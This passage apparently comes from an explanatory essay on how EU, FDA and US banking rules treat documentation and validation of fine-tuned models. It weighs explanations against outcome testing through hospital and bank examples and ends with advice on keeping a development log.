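The technical documentation requirement is the most relevant to fine-tuning recipes. The provider must describe how it used or modified someone else's model, where the training data came from, and how it selected, labelled and cleaned that data. It must also give reasons for its key design choices and include its test methods, metrics and signed test reports.

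A hospital that removed near-duplicate letters would have to describe its method and would be wise to explain the choice, for example by saying that repeated letters may encourage the model to memorise text. It would not have to check whether the step helped by training the model again without it. The Act requires much fuller records than the US guidance does, but a confidently stated, mistaken rationale could satisfy its documentation rule as easily as a correct one.

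The Act also gives people harmed by certain decisions, such as a loan refusal, a right to an explanation. If the decision was based on a listed high-risk system, they can ask the organisation that used it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. As in US credit law, the explanation covers only that individual decision.

Like the FDA, the EU lets providers plan changes in advance. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider defined and documented at the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment.

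### Should regulators require explanations or results?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that a careful test of whether a system is accurate and reliable in a defined use is worth more than a plausible explanation of how it works, because medical theories are often incomplete or wrong. Doctors prescribed aspirin, for example, for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked.

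*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) similarly argues that current explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor that a particular output is right, and that thorough validation is a better safeguard.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, distrusts explanations that researchers add to a black box afterwards. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that organisations should instead use models simple enough for people to follow. One of her examples uses a few short rules about age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again, and is about as accurate as a proprietary score that courts use. She suggests a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable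 model exists.

That rule could greatly affect the invented bank's model for predicting defaults, which works from a table of incomes, debts and missed payments. It would hardly affect the hospital, because nobody has a short list of rules that can summarise a discharge letter. Rudin's argument is strongest for decisions where organisations least need a language model.

London's argument depends on being able to measure the results that matter, which can be hard. The bank may wait years to learn which borrowers default. The hospital's doctors would have to check tens of thousands of summaries to show that dangerous omissions are very rare. Nobody has shown that interpretability tools can find such rare failures, so explanations are not a proven substitute for these checks.

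In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argue that even a complete account of how a model works doesn't show whether its rules are justified, and that regulators also need to know how its developers made their decisions. The EU's documentation rules follow a similar idea. For example, a reviewer who reads that a hospital left all letters from its kidney ward out of the fine-tuning data can ask for tests on kidney patients, even if no one knows how the exclusion changed the model's weights.

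Records of this kind help regulators find questionable choices but cannot show their effects. To measure the effect of a questionable choice, a regulator could ask for a controlled comparison. Testing the hospital's rule for duplicates this way would take little work apart from the grading. Requiring a comparison for every choice would be excessive, because the doctors who do the grading would be better employed looking for dangerous errors in the model that patients will depend on.

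### What a fine-tuner can file

| Rules | Force for a fine-tuned generative model | Account of causes | What the organisation can provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banking guidance, April 2026 | None; outside its scope | Not required | Voluntarily, a validation report with reasons for key choices, benchmarks and later outcomes |
| OCC examiner framework | No duties for banks | Not required | Records of purpose, data, tests and monitoring, ready for an examiner |
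| FDA change control plan | Optional, but changes must follow the authorised plan | Expected effects of planned changes, separately and together | Description of changes, protocol and impact assessment |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Binding above the computing threshold | Not required | Documentation of the modification and a summary of its training data |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Rationale for key choices, without proof of effect | Technical documentation, data records and signed test reports |

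Only some of these documents are submitted to a regulator. A manufacturer sends its change control plan to the FDA, but a bank normally keeps its validation reports and shows them to examiners.

An organisation can build most of these documents from one log kept during development. For each choice, the log should record what the team did, why, and how strong the evidence was. The hospital might write that it removed near-duplicates after comparing 11 runs with them and 11 without, and give the difference with its margin of error. It might also write that it took the learning rate from a published recipe without testing another, and that it chose the LoRA rank because a higher one did not fit in memory. Those last two reasons are acceptable, and recording them keeps later readers from assuming that the team had shown those settings to be best.

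The log should also include the recipes that failed and the number of times the team used each test set. Otherwise, a reviewer who sees one good score cannot tell whether it came from the first model the team trained or the best of 20. The team should keep the base model's exact version, the seeds, the training data and the weights of the released model, so that someone can repeat a comparison if a patient is harmed. If the training data includes patient records, the team also has to establish how long it may lawfully keep them.
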